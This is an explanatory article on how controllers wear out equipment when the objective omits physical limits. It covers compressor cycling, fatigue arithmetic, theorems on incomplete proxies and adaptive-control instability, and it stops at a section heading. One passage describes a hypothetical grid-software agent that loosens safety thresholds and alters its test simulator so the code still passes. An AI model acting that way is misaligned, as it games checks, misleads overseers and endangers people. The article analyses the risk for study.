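# How automatic controllers damage the equipment they run when wear and other physical limits are left out

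## What a controller optimises, and how machines wear out

An automatic controller reads sensors on a machine and adjusts the machine to meet a target. Suppose a heat pump's controller is rewarded only for low electricity cost and a comfortable room. Every start wears the compressor a little, but the reward doesn't account for that wear, so the controller may switch the compressor on and off all day if that saves a few cents. The compressor can then fail early, even though the bills and the room temperature looked excellent.

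Ahmed, Dixit and Brusey (2026), in *Learning to Modulate, Not to Cycle*, observe that most studies of learning controllers for buildings reward only comfort and energy cost, and rarely measure how often the trained controller starts the machine. They assume a compressor that costs about €2,000 and has a rated life of about 150,000 starts. It would take about 400 years to reach that limit at one start a day, but less than nine at one start every half hour, the fastest rate possible for a controller that decides every 15 minutes. Leaving starts out of the reward may therefore do no harm or a great deal, depending on how often the controller happens to start the compressor after training.

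The heat pump illustrates a specification failure, in which the controller meets its objective and constraints but produces a result its owners did not want. The objective (in a learning controller, the reward) is the quantity that designers build or train the controller to maximise. A constraint is a limit that the controller must stay within, whatever the effect on the objective. Electricity cost and room temperature are proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for what the owners care about, which presumably includes having a working heat pump next winter. The compressor's limited tolerance for starts is an unmodelled limit, a physical limit missing from the controller's objective, constraints, sensors or simulator.

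### The layers of plant control

Most plants have several layers of controllers, with fast regulators at the bottom. Each regulator compares one measurement with a setpoint, the target value, and moves an actuator, the part that carries out a command, such as a valve or a motor. The simplest kind is a thermostat that switches the heating fully on below one temperature and fully off above another. Most other regulators in buildings are at least proportional-integral (PI) loops, according to *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026). A PI loop sets the actuator from the present error plus a running total of past errors. The running total removes the small permanent offset that a purely proportional response leaves.

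A supervisory controller chooses setpoints for the regulators below it and switches equipment on and off, leaving fast control to them. In chemical plants, the regulators act within seconds, and setpoints are chosen on economic grounds every few hours or days, as *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023) describes.

The protection system is separate from both and trips or blocks the machine at a fixed limit, whatever the controller commands. To count as independent, it needs its own sensors, logic and final elements, such as shutdown valves, according to *Safety Instrumented Systems*, a university course text (Lundteigen, 2026). A typical pressure function raises an alarm at a lower threshold and closes the valve at a higher one. Human operators deal with whatever the automatic layers cannot.

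One example is the simulated chemical plant in *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (Alhazmi, 2026). PI loops adjust eleven valves and an agitator every 36 seconds. The supervisor is a large language model doing work that usually falls to control-room operators. It can change setpoints, switch on extra control loops or start prepared procedures, but it cannot move a valve directly. Interlocks halt the plant if reactor pressure passes 3,000 kPa, if reactor temperature passes 175 °C, or if the liquid in any of three vessels leaves its permitted range. None of these interlocks depends on how often a valve has moved. Interlocks like these catch sudden excursions but miss damage that builds up within the permitted ranges.

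### Reinforcement learning and model predictive control

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. At each time step the controller receives measurements and issues an action, and a formula then turns the outcome into a number, the reward *r*. Training favours actions that raise the return, a sum over all the steps to come:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\, r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

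The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. In buildings, the reward is typically minus a weighted sum of energy cost and the number of degrees by which rooms fall outside a comfort band. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a live trial on the chillers of two commercial buildings with a simpler reward, which was minus the energy used in each five-minute step. The controller's actions included switching equipment on and off.

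The learning process maximises the reward "exactly as written", in the words of Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues, and small details of the formula can matter a good deal. *From Data to Valves* (2026) describes a valve controller that gets no bonus for using less energy than a target, because with such a bonus it would earn reward for keeping the valve shut while comfort collapsed.

The discount factor also limits how far ahead consequences count. Ahmed and colleagues set γ to 0.99 with 15-minute steps, so a reward 17 hours away has half the weight of an immediate one, and a reward a month away has less than a trillionth. Even a large penalty for a broken compressor would hardly affect choices made months before it broke. With these settings, a penalty for wear has to be applied when the wear happens, which is why their reward penalises each start.

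Model predictive control does its optimising while the plant runs. At each step the controller uses an explicit model of the plant to predict where different plans would lead over a short future. It picks the cheapest plan that respects the constraints, carries out only the first step, then measures again and repeats the whole calculation. In symbols, it chooses actions *u* to minimise

$$\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \ell(x_k, u_k) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k)$$

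and to limits on *x* and *u*, where *x* is the state of the plant, *ℓ* the cost of one step, *f* the model and *N* the number of steps in the plan. Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, count explicit constraints among the method's advantages, since reinforcement learning struggles with safety, but they add that the guarantee holds only relative to the model. A limit of four starts an hour, for example, binds only if something in *x* keeps count of starts.

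### How use consumes a machine's life

Wear, in the broad sense, is the gradual loss of a machine's remaining life through use. It has several physical causes, and a controller's decisions affect most of them.

Cycling means repeated starting and stopping, or repeated movement between high and low load. In a power station, it causes wear largely through temperature changes. Every start and stop puts large thermal and pressure stresses on the turbines and steam lines, according to Power Magazine's *Cost Benefits of a Cycling Analysis on a Combined Cycle Unit*. WECC, which coordinates the grid of western North America, says that thick parts warm more slowly than thin ones and that the temperature differences between components lead to fatigue damage. How soon parts begin to fail depends on the type and frequency of cycling and on how much creep (the slow stretching of hot metal under load)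 they have already undergone, according to a report from NREL, the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory.

Starts therefore differ in cost. EPRI Journal's *Understanding the Price of Flexible Operations*, from the American electricity industry's research institute, gives illustrative figures of $41,000 in fuel and potential damage for starting a unit that is still hot and $96,000 for a cold one. However, a hot start damages some components more than a cold start does.

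Abrasion removes material where surfaces rub or where a fluid carries hard particles, so a valve that constantly makes small corrections wears down its seals. Batteries age through chemical side reactions that use up the material that stores charge, and heat, heavy cycling and long periods at full charge generally speed up these reactions. Jarosz, Zagorowska and Baranowski (2025), in *Recent advances in data-driven methods for degradation modelling across applications*, group mechanical, thermal and chemical decline together as degradation because similar statistical methods can describe them all.

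Fatigue has the most developed arithmetic. It is the growth of cracks under repeated loads, each of them far too small to break the part at once, and the damage does not heal when the part rests. Engineers load specimens over and over until they break, and plot the size of the stress swing, Δs, against the number of cycles to failure, N. For welded steel the usual curve is

$$N = K\,\Delta s^{-m}$$

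Maljaars, Leander and colleagues (2025), in *Models and methods for probabilistic safety assessment of steel structures*, fit the relation N = K/Sᵐ, where N is the number of cycles to failure and S is the stress swing, to published tests of one common welded detail in which 1,477 specimens failed. With m fixed at 3 and stress in megapascals (MPa), the average of log₁₀ K is 12.54. At that average, the detail lasts about 3.47 million cycles at a swing of 100 MPa and one-eighth as many, about 433,000, at 200 MPa.

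Real loads mix large and small swings. Miner's rule adds them up by treating each cycle as using a fixed fraction of the part's life:

$$D = \sum_i \frac{n_i}{N_i}$$

Here n_i is the number of swings of size i that the part has undergone, N_i is the number that would break it if all swings were that size, and the part is expected to fail when the damage D is near 1.

A welded bracket on a pump, for example, might go through 200 stress swings of 100 MPa a day as the load changes, plus one swing of 200 MPa each time the pump starts and stops. With 10 starts a day, the daily damage is 200/3,470,000 + 10/433,000, or about 0.000081, and D reaches 1 after some 12,400 days, or 34 years. If a new controller starts the pump 100 times a day and changes nothing else, the daily damage rises to about 0.000289 and the bracket's expected life falls to nine and a half years. The pump's daily output figures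 won't show the difference if it still moves the same amount of water.

The lifetimes are rough estimates. In the tests that Maljaars and colleagues collected, one standard deviation of scatter is enough to halve or double a specimen's life. They give D at failure a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The rule also ignores the order in which loads arrive, and Hectors (2020) warns that it can badly overestimate how long a part will last. The comparison between the two controllers is more reliable than either lifetime, because K scales both lifetimes by the same factor.

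Swings below a certain size do no damage to a sound weld, but once larger swings have started a crack, some of these smaller ones help it grow. A controller that adds a few hard starts may therefore make ordinary running more damaging too.

### Where a limit can be missing

A physical limit can be missing from four places.

- The objective: the reward in *Reinforcement Learning (RL) Meets Urban Climate Modeling* (2025), a study of heating and cooling, has a term for energy and a term for discomfort, and none for the equipment.
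- The constraints: Alhazmi enforces a minimum time between setpoint changes, and without such a rule a supervisor could reverse its last move at every decision.
- The sensors: a working robot has no direct reading of the true health of its joints, as *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* (2026) points out.
- The model or simulator: Ahmed and colleagues let their simulated compressor run at almost zero capacity, whereas a real variable-speed machine needs at least 10 to 20% to run stably.

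Adding wear to a controller's reward often means adding inputs too. When Ahmed and colleagues added a wear term, they also had to give the controller two new inputs: whether the compressor was on at the previous step, and how long it had been in that state. Without the first input, a controller cannot distinguish an "on" command that starts the compressor from one that keeps it running.

Models fitted to a plant's own records can also mislead because those records reflect the existing controller's decisions. In the logs used in *From Data to Valves*, valves tended to be open when rooms were hot because the existing controller opened them in response. For some units, the fitted model reproduced this correlation but not the valve's effect on room temperature. More data of the same kind would not necessarily have helped. The engineers added separate physical models instead.

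Wear is easy to leave out, partly because it is slow. Ahmed and colleagues' training episodes last 14 days, which is normal for simulated heating but too short for a compressor to wear out. Wear is also hard to measure. An energy meter gives a new reading every few minutes, but Wu, Kuo and colleagues (2025) note in *Prolonging Tool Life* that no sensor directly measures the lifespan of a tool used by a robot. To estimate a tool's remaining useful life, meaning how much more it could be used before it failed, they had to simulate the stresses inside it, sort them into cycles and apply Miner's rule. The estimate was available only after each attempt at the task had ended.

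Gas and coal plants that follow the ups and downs of wind and solar power cycle more and often sell less electricity. Stephen Storm, an engineer quoted by EPRI Journal, describes budget holders who respond to the lower sales by cutting the plant's maintenance budget just as it needs more maintenance. NREL studied a coal plant that was designed to start cold only a few times a year, but whose units averaged 1,760 starts each over their lifetimes, 523 of them cold. The managers knew that cycling was affecting the plant, but they never worked out what the wear cost. They also had a reason to keep start-up costs out of their bids, since a unit that bid too high would not be called on to run. Planners left out wear too in a large study of wind and solar power on the western American grid. The study counted start-up costs and the cost of running at part load, and NREL examined the extra wear and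 tear in a follow-up.

Sabotage can also wreck a machine through its controller, but a saboteur intends the damage and alters commands, setpoints or readings to cause it. NIST, the US standards institute, lists structural and accidental events under separate headings in its 2023 *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*. In a specification failure, nobody has tampered with anything, and investigators looking for intruders would find the controller working as delivered.

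Bad tuning is harder to distinguish from a specification failure, because both wear out equipment without anyone intending harm. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe heating circuits that share one supply. When one valve moves, the pressure at the others changes and they move in response, so the whole set may "hunt", oscillating without settling. This wears the valves, but it also makes the flows unsteady, so an engineer can see the fault in the loops' performance and look for better settings. In a specification failure, the controller performs well by its own measures, and better optimisation doesn't fix the problem. Theorists have proved that, for some kinds of objective, optimising harder runs down whatever the objective omits.

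Bad tuning can be hard to distinguish from bad specification. A thermostat with a narrow gap between its on and off temperatures holds the room closer to the setpoint, but it switches the boiler more often and wears it out faster. An installer who picked that gap carelessly has tuned the thermostat badly. But if the owner asked for the steadiest possible temperature and didn't mention the boiler, the thermostat has done what was specified, and the specification is at fault, even though the device doesn't learn.

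## What theory proves about objectives and models that leave things out

The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) described the general pattern behind specification failures in a short online comment, *Of myths and moonshine*. When an objective depends on only some of a system's variables, he wrote, an optimiser "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be very bad for them.

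The word "often" is needed because an optimiser pushes a variable missing from its objective only if doing so yields more of something the objective counts. It then keeps pushing for as long as the score improves. Wearing out the compressor does not improve a heating controller's score, but starting it frequently may, and frequent starts cause wear. The word "unconstrained" is needed too, because a hard limit of four starts an hour would stop the controller at four.

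For some tasks, the objective can capture everything people want. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) contrasts proving a precisely stated theorem, where a sound proof checker accepts exactly the results people want, with driving, where nobody knows how to write down "safely and comfortably" in full. Running a machine is closer to driving, although engineers can say roughly how long they want a compressor to last. The obstacle is that they usually have no measurement of its remaining life to include in the objective.

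### When optimisers trade away what the objective omits

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved theorems about this pattern in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They use "human" for any designer and "robot" for any AI system. Their proofs don't depend on how the robot optimises, so the results apply to older automatic optimisers as well as to ones that learn.

The state of the world is a list of L numbers, s = (s₁, …, s_L), called attributes. The human cares about all of them and prefers more of each, so the human's utility U(s) is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute. Resources are limited, which the model expresses as

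$$C(s) \le 0$$

where C is also continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute. Improving anything therefore uses up part of a shared budget. Each attribute i also has a lower bound, bᵢ, below which it cannot fall. The human gives the robot a proxy that depends on only J of the attributes, with J smaller than L. The robot then moves the state smoothly through feasible states until the proxy approaches its highest possible value, or grows for ever if it has no highest value.

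By Theorem 1, if the proxy is continuous and strictly increasing in the attributes it mentions, and this process settles at a final state, then every unmentioned attribute is at its lower bound in that state. If an unmentioned attribute were still above its bound, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed budget to increase an attribute in the proxy, and raise its score, so the state would not have settled.

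A lower bound might be harmless, but Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit. Suppose that, for every level of utility u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u is compact, meaning here that it includes its own edges and does not stretch to infinity in any direction. Loosely, any sufficiently large change to the world is either impossible or bad. Then, for any u, fully optimising any incomplete proxy of this kind leaves utility at or below u, provided that the lower bound of some unmentioned attribute is low enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that if the sets are not all compact, the guarantee of harm fails for at least some proxies.

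They give a sufficient condition in terms of sensitivity, which is the extra utility that a small amount of budget buys when the robot spends it on one attribute:

$$\text{sensitivity of } i = \frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i}$$

The sets are compact if U and C are both sums of separate terms, one for each attribute, if the slopes of C stay above some positive number, and if each attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero, without ever rising, as the attribute grows. The last condition means that the human gains less and less from each further improvement in the same attribute.

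Their own example is a content recommendation system with four attributes (advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being) whose squares sum to at most 100. They tried every pair of attributes as the proxy, and each time true utility eventually fell below its starting level.

Suppose a machine has only three attributes: energy saved, comfort and machine life. Each is at least 0, their squares sum to at most 100, and the total value to the owner is their plain sum. A controller that maximises energy saved plus comfort, starting from a balanced 5.77 each, trades away machine life until it reaches 0, and the total falls from 17.3 to 14.1. The table follows a controller that starts instead with a well-preserved machine that does too little.

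| Energy saved | Comfort | Machine life | What the controller maximises | Owner's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| 4.24 | 4.24 | 8 | 8.5 | 16.5 |
| 5.77 | 5.77 | 5.77 | 11.5 | 17.3 |
| 6.75 | 6.75 | 3 | 13.5 | 16.5 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

This owner ends up slightly better off than at the start, with 14.1 instead of 14, even though the machine is worn out. Leaving something out of the objective is not always harmful, and in the first half of the table it helps. But the controller's score keeps rising through the last row, so it doesn't show when the owner should have stopped.

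Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that for general-purpose AI nobody can locate this turning point in advance, because there is no mathematical description of the gap between the proxy and what the developer wants. Someone who can measure a compressor's life and put a price on it has such a description, at least for that one omission. They also point out that training never satisfies its objective exactly, because the network cannot represent every possible behaviour, the training data are only a sample, and the search stops before it finds the optimum. A learning controller might therefore, by luck, stop at the point shown in the third row of the table, whereas Theorem 1 assumes that the optimiser reaches the optimum.

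Several of the theorems' other conditions may not hold for real machines. Machine life cannot fall below zero, so the loss in the example is limited, much as wearing out the €2,000 compressor can cost its owner only a limited amount. Unlimited loss requires an omitted attribute that can fall much further, such as the safety of people near a pressure vessel.

Designers can also deliberately break the condition that the proxy is strictly increasing. *From Data to Valves* gives its valve controller no bonus for using less energy than the target, so once the controller reaches the target, it gains nothing by sacrificing anything else for further savings.

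The most important condition for wear is that C increases in every attribute, so that giving up some machine life always allows more of something else. This does not always hold. If each start wastes electricity, a controller that minimises electricity use already avoids starts, which also makes the machine last longer. Once electricity prices vary through the day, extra starts may save more money than they cost, so the controller can again gain by shortening the machine's life. Whether the missing term puts a machine at risk can therefore depend on the electricity tariff.

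### Remedies inside the model

One remedy is to forbid the controller from trading away anything its objective leaves out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a robot that must keep every unmentioned attribute at its starting value, with a proxy that equals the human's true utility when those attributes stay fixed. Every gain in the proxy is then an equal gain in utility (Proposition 2). In the table, machine life would stay at 8 and the controller would stop in the second row, with a total of 16.5. The owner would give up the last 0.8 of possible value in exchange for this guarantee. A plant could approximate the constraint by capping starts per day at their present rate.

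Another remedy is to let the human step in at regular intervals to change the proxy or switch the robot off. Without further assumptions, this cannot guarantee a gain. Before the first inspection, the robot might greatly shorten the machine's life for a tiny improvement in comfort, so the only sure way to avoid a loss is to switch it off immediately, which gains nothing (Proposition 3).

A proxy that leaves out attributes can still be useful if the robot is efficient, meaning that it never gives up more of anything than its gain requires. By Theorem 3, the proxy should then include the J attributes with the highest sensitivities, provided that these sensitivities are strictly higher than the rest. Close to the starting state, anything an efficient robot does to raise that proxy also raises true utility. In the machine example, the sensitivity of an attribute is 1 divided by twice its value.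 At (3, 3, 8), the sensitivities of energy, comfort and machine life are 1/6, 1/6 and 1/16, so energy and comfort are the right two attributes to optimise. At (7, 7, 1), they are 1/14, 1/14 and 1/2, so a proxy without machine life would do harm at once.

The human can repeat this at each inspection, listing the most sensitive attributes afresh. If the robot moves slowly enough between inspections, utility keeps improving until the top J + 1 sensitivities are equal (Proposition 4). With three attributes and a proxy that covers two, this happens at the balanced state worth 17.3. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that if U is concave and C convex, combining frozen attributes with regular updates leads to the best possible state.

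These remedies require the robot to act slowly, which is easy to arrange for wear because a compressor cannot lose years of life between monthly inspections. To know when to change the proxy, the human must also be able to see the whole state, including machine life, which is harder. The controller can learn of the omission only from the human, unless it can infer what the designer meant from the incomplete reward.

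### Objectives that mention everything but get it slightly wrong

An objective that includes a wear term can still be too simple. The term might penalize every start equally, although a cold start can cost a power station more than twice as much as a hot one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems do not cover that case, because their proxies either leave an attribute out or can represent it in any way. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) report in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that Neth, in a review of the earlier work, objected that a proxy can respond to every attribute and still be simpler than what people value.

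Cross and colleagues study proxies that are wrong in only a few places. In their simplest version the world has a finite number of states, |X|, and humans rate each one between 0 and 1. Training guarantees that the agent's ratings differ from the human ones in at most a fraction β of the states. A set of ratings is catastrophic if, as the agent's power to optimise grows without limit, the expected human value of the outcome always falls to the lowest value on offer. If humans rate some states above others but none at a perfect 1, catastrophic ratings can pass the test whenever

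$$\beta \ge \frac{1}{|X|}$$

which means whenever the test tolerates a single wrong state.

In their example, two trains approach a junction with two switches, which an agent sets. Humans rate the four settings 0.9 (both trains go straight), 0.7 and 0.4 (one train turns), and 0 (both turn and crash). The agent gives the first three settings the same ratings but rates the crash 1.0, so it chooses the crash even though it agrees with the humans on three-quarters of the states.

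The result shows that such an agent could pass the test, but not how likely training is to produce one. If we assume, for illustration, that the one wrong state is equally likely to be any of the four and that its false rating is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the crash gets the highest rating one time in forty. A separate interlock that blocked the crash setting would remove the danger, since the agent's remaining ratings are correct.

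The prospects are also better when many outcomes would fully satisfy the owner. If humans rate m states as perfect and use at least three different ratings, catastrophic ratings can pass only when β is at least (m + 1)/|X|. Someone who is equally happy with hundreds of heating schedules therefore leaves more room for error than someone who wants one exact result. But in a continuous version of the model, Cross and colleagues find that catastrophic proxies exist no matter how strict the test is.

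Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask instead how much a designer would have to tell a very capable agent to make its objective safe. They consider a fixed objective that scores only outcomes and measure the information in bits:

$$I \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\; d_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^{\dagger})\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\bar V + \bar\sigma/2)\big)$$

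Here I is the information the objective contains about the designer's wishes, and V† is the lowest average value that counts as safe. V̄ and σ̄ are the mean and standard deviation of the value that results from optimising the best objective anyone could write without knowing those wishes. The d_KL term measures how far apart two probabilities are. The chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried is averaged over possible environments, and p is that average for the outcome where it is highest. With V† at 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 at 0.001, the objective needs about four million bits if p is one in a million, and eight if p is one half.

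The theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so you can't infer how good one outcome is from the value of another. Marklund and colleagues call this a limitation and extend the result to groups of outcomes that share a value. The assumption fits wear poorly, because extra starts shorten a compressor's life on almost any day of the year. A designer who writes "each start costs 1.3 cents" therefore specifies the effect of wear on a vast number of possible days in one line.

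The argument does apply to machinery when the objective leaves out something nobody has thought of. Marklund and colleagues imagine a highly capable coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing periodic simulation tests. Most outages in their example come from protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds and then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. Designers can usually patch a loophole like this once they find it, but they cannot list all of them beforehand. But Marklund and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, some imperfect objective combined with a limited amount of optimisation does better than leaving things alone. The middle of the table above shows the same pattern.

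Adding a wear term to the objective can also make a controller neglect its task. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a simple world in which one state is the real goal, with a very large reward M, and another is only a useful step towards it. After reaching the goal, the agent must spend a long time in an ordinary state. If the designer gives the useful step a reward of M/20, an agent that maximises its average reward stays there forever and never moves on to the goal. Machine health is a useful step of this kind, so a controller that received a small reward for every hour its standby pump stayed in perfect condition might never switch the pump on.

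### Why a broken machine may cost the controller almost nothing

A broken heat pump heats nothing, but the three-attribute example allows full comfort from a machine with no life left. With a real heat pump, a controller that planned years ahead and had a model of how compressors fail would protect the compressor to preserve future comfort, even without a wear term in its objective. The best reason to doubt that the theorems apply to wear is that nearly everything else the controller is rewarded for depends on machine life.

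Discounting takes most of that incentive away. Suppose a learning controller earns the same reward r at every step for ever. Its return is

$$r + \gamma r + \gamma^2 r + \dots = \frac{r}{1-\gamma}$$

With the discount factor γ at 0.99, as in Ahmed and colleagues' heat pump study, this comes to 100r, the amount 100 steps would earn without discounting. At 15 minutes a step, the controller's effective horizon is about 25 hours. Losing the machine immediately and permanently therefore reduces the controller's return by the equivalent of 25 hours of normal service.

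Suppose the heat is worth 10 cents per step. All future heat from the heat pump is then worth €10 in the controller's objective, while a new compressor costs the owner about €2,000. If the breakdown is a week (672 steps) away, the loss shrinks by a factor of about 860, to just over one cent. The controller would therefore cause that breakdown if doing so saved two cents today.

A longer horizon is possible in principle, but reaching nine years at 15 minutes a step requires a γ of about 0.999997. The controller would also need to encounter breakdowns in training, or at least have a model of them, because it can't learn about failure from a simulator in which compressors never fail, whatever the discount factor. Model predictive control is similarly limited. It plans N steps ahead and accounts for what happens afterwards only if the designer adds a penalty that depends on the plan's final state.

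Some rewards even favor a breakdown. In the chiller trial, the reward was the negative of the energy used, so a broken-down chiller would score perfectly, and only constraints or human operators could steer the controller toward a working one. When the reward includes comfort, a breakdown lowers the reward in cold weather but not in mild weather.

### Why the best command is often all or nothing

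The theorems so far concern where an optimiser ends up, but wear from cycling also depends on how the controller gets there. A result from optimal control theory, much older than learning controllers, is that when the objective is linear in the command, the optimal strategy often uses only the two extremes, fully on and fully off. Engineers call this bang-bang control.

Take a hot-water store with temperature x, heated by a machine whose command u can lie anywhere between 0 and a maximum. Heat leaks out at a rate proportional to x, so the temperature changes at the rate −ax + bu. Running the machine costs p per unit of command, where p follows the electricity price, and a term q(x) charges for water that is too cold. By Pontryagin's principle, the best command at each moment is the one that minimises

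$$H = q(x) + p\,u + \lambda(-a x + b\,u)$$

Here λ is the change in future cost from making the store one degree warmer now. It is usually negative because stored heat reduces the need to run the machine later. The terms in u add up to (p + λb)u, which is a straight line in u, so its lowest point is at one of the two limits on u. The machine should be off when p + λb is positive and at full power when it is negative. Intermediate power can be optimal only if p + λb stays at exactly zero for a while, as can happen when the controller holds a temperature steady.

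The result holds for any controller that minimises such a cost, whether by calculation or by learning, and learning controllers have shown the same behaviour on simulated heat pumps. The result doesn't by itself imply many starts, since a machine might switch on and off only once a day. The number of starts depends on how often p + λb changes sign, and a price that jumps up and down can make the sign change constantly.

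Suppose that a heat pump draws 2 kilowatts, must run for 12 hours a day, and feeds a tank large enough that the timing hardly matters. The electricity price alternates every 15 minutes between 20 and 24 cents per kilowatt-hour. Ignoring heat losses, the plan with the lowest electricity bill is to run only in the cheap quarter-hours, which costs €4.80 a day and needs 48 starts. Running in one 12-hour block costs €5.28 and needs one start. If a €2,000 compressor lasts 150,000 starts, each start causes 1.33 cents of wear, or 64 cents a day for the first plan and about 1 cent for the second. The first plan therefore saves 48 cents a day on electricity but adds about 63 cents of wear, leaving the owner about 15 cents a day worse off.

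If each start is charged at 1.33 cents, the cheapest plan needs at most two starts a day, since each extra start saves only about 1 cent of electricity. In general, a switching cost separates the point where the machine should turn on from the point where it should turn off, like the gap in a thermostat. The controller still runs the machine at full power or not at all, but it switches less often.

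A quadratic cost has a different effect. Adding ½ρu² to the cost bends the straight line into a curve with its lowest point at

$$u = -\frac{p + \lambda b}{\rho}$$

or at the nearest limit if this value falls outside the permitted range. The command now varies smoothly, and with a large enough ρ a variable-speed heat pump in the example would run all day at close to half power, a little above it in the cheap quarter-hours. But the quadratic term penalises high output, and starts become rarer only as a by-product. A compressor still has to cycle when the house needs less than its lowest stable output. On a fixed-speed machine a quadratic term can't smooth anything, because the machine has only two settings.

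### When the model leaves out part of the plant

A controller with a complete objective can still fail if its designer's model of the plant leaves something out. The classic case comes from adaptive control in the early 1980s. An adaptive controller adjusts its own gains while it runs, so that a plant with unknown properties responds like a reference model chosen by the designer. It changes with experience, as controllers that learn to maximise a reward do, but it has no reward and belongs with the older automatic controllers.

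By about 1980, theorists had proved that several adaptive schemes were stable. The proofs assumed that the designer knew the plant's relative degree, which is roughly the number of lags, one after another, between the command and the output. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, objected that no physical plant meets this assumption, because every plant has fast dynamics that the model omits. They simulated the following one:

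$$y = \frac{2}{s+1}\cdot\frac{229}{s^2+30s+229}\;u$$

Here s stands for differentiation with respect to time, u is the command and y is the output. The first fraction is the part the designer knows about, a simple lag with a time constant of one second. The second is the part left out, a pair of well-damped lags. They die away about 15 times faster and don't affect the steady output, so most engineers would be content to ignore them.

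The controller sets u = k_r r + k_y y, where r is the target, and adapts the two gains from starting values of 1.14 and −0.65. On the simplified plant, the loop is stable for every negative value of k_y. On the full plant, a standard stability test finds that the loop becomes unstable when k_y falls below about −17. The omitted lags therefore do no harm as long as the adaptation keeps k_y well above −17.

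It does not always do so. Each gain changes at a rate proportional to the output error e multiplied by the signal w that the gain acts on. Suppose that both contain an oscillation at the same frequency, with w = b + c sin ωt and e = a sin(ωt + φ). Their product has a constant part,

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,a\,c\cos\varphi$$

so the gain drifts steadily in one direction for as long as the error persists. Rohrs and colleagues held the target at a constant 2.0 and added a disturbance of 0.5 sin 8t to the output. The output appeared to settle into a steady ripple while k_y crept away, until the loop became unstable. A constant disturbance eventually had the same effect. Smaller disturbances only postpone the end: halving the part of the disturbance that remains in the output makes the process take four times as long.

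Instability can also develop much faster. At 16.1 radians per second, the controlled plant delays the signal by exactly half a cycle (180 degrees), so each correction arrives with its sign reversed and increases the error it was meant to cancel. With a target of 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t, the oscillation and the gains grew together until the loop became unstable, at gains that would have been safe if they had stayed fixed. A slightly larger oscillation at 8 radians per second, where the delay is 133 degrees, did no harm when it was part of the target.

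All of this happened in simulation. On real equipment, an unstable loop could throw the actuator from one end of its range to the other. An operator watching only the output would have had little warning during the slow drift, because the value drifting toward the limit was inside the controller.

An earlier version of the paper (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1983) concluded that the existing algorithms could not count as "serious practical alternatives" to other methods. The published version allows their use where engineers can guarantee stability, for instance by switching to a known stable backup controller.

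The control theorist Karl Johan Åström offered another explanation in a commentary printed with the 1985 paper. A constant target carries enough information to determine only one gain. If a controller adjusts two, a whole line of pairs fits equally well, and disturbances push the gains along that line. A target that oscillates slowly and strongly enough determines both gains. Where nobody can choose the target, Åström suggested monitoring how much information the signals carry, and adding test signals or switching off the adaptation when they carry too little.

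Rohrs and colleagues accepted that informative signals help, but warned that the margin for error they provide may be extremely small. Neither side counted the wear that test signals add by making a valve or motor move more.

Later work focused on stopping the drift directly. A dead zone halts adaptation when the error is no larger than the expected disturbance, and leakage pulls the gains gently back towards preset values. Projection keeps the gains inside a boundary that the designer chooses. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, use a smooth form of projection to prove robustness to unmodelled dynamics, with flight control in mind. Their proof covers linear plants whose internal states can all be measured. *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics*, an MIT thesis on the same class of plants, notes that usable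 stability margins for adaptive systems had been an open problem since the field's foundations were laid in the early 1980s.

To choose a safe boundary for k_y, the designer has to know something about the missing dynamics, although a rough limit is much easier to find than a full model. For the plant above, keeping k_y above −10 would prevent the instability. Rohrs and colleagues also simulated a plant whose omitted part was less well damped, 100/(s² + 8s + 100). If the slow part is the same as before, that loop goes unstable at about −4.4, so a boundary at −10 would not protect it.

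### How often real plants meet the conditions

The theorems don't show how common their conditions are. The conditions Rohrs and colleagues assumed look almost universal, since every plant has fast dynamics outside its model and some disturbance that never goes away. But their counterexample applied to the algorithms as published, and in 1985 Åström pointed to several practical adaptive systems that were more cautious and already monitored their signals or suspended adaptation.

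In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, whether an optimiser sacrifices machine life depends on whether doing so improves what the objective measures. For a particular chiller or pump, that depends on its tariff, its start-up losses and the limits its installer set. To find out, an operator would need to count starts with and without the optimiser and put a price on each start.

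## Simulated heating and cooling plants

In a simulator, researchers can easily count how often equipment starts and can test different controllers under the same weather. Two studies have used simulators to test learning controllers with wear in mind. One rewarded the controller for dividing running time equally between two chillers, the machines that make cold water for a building's air conditioning. The other penalized the controller each time it started a heat pump's compressor.

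### A reward for equal running time

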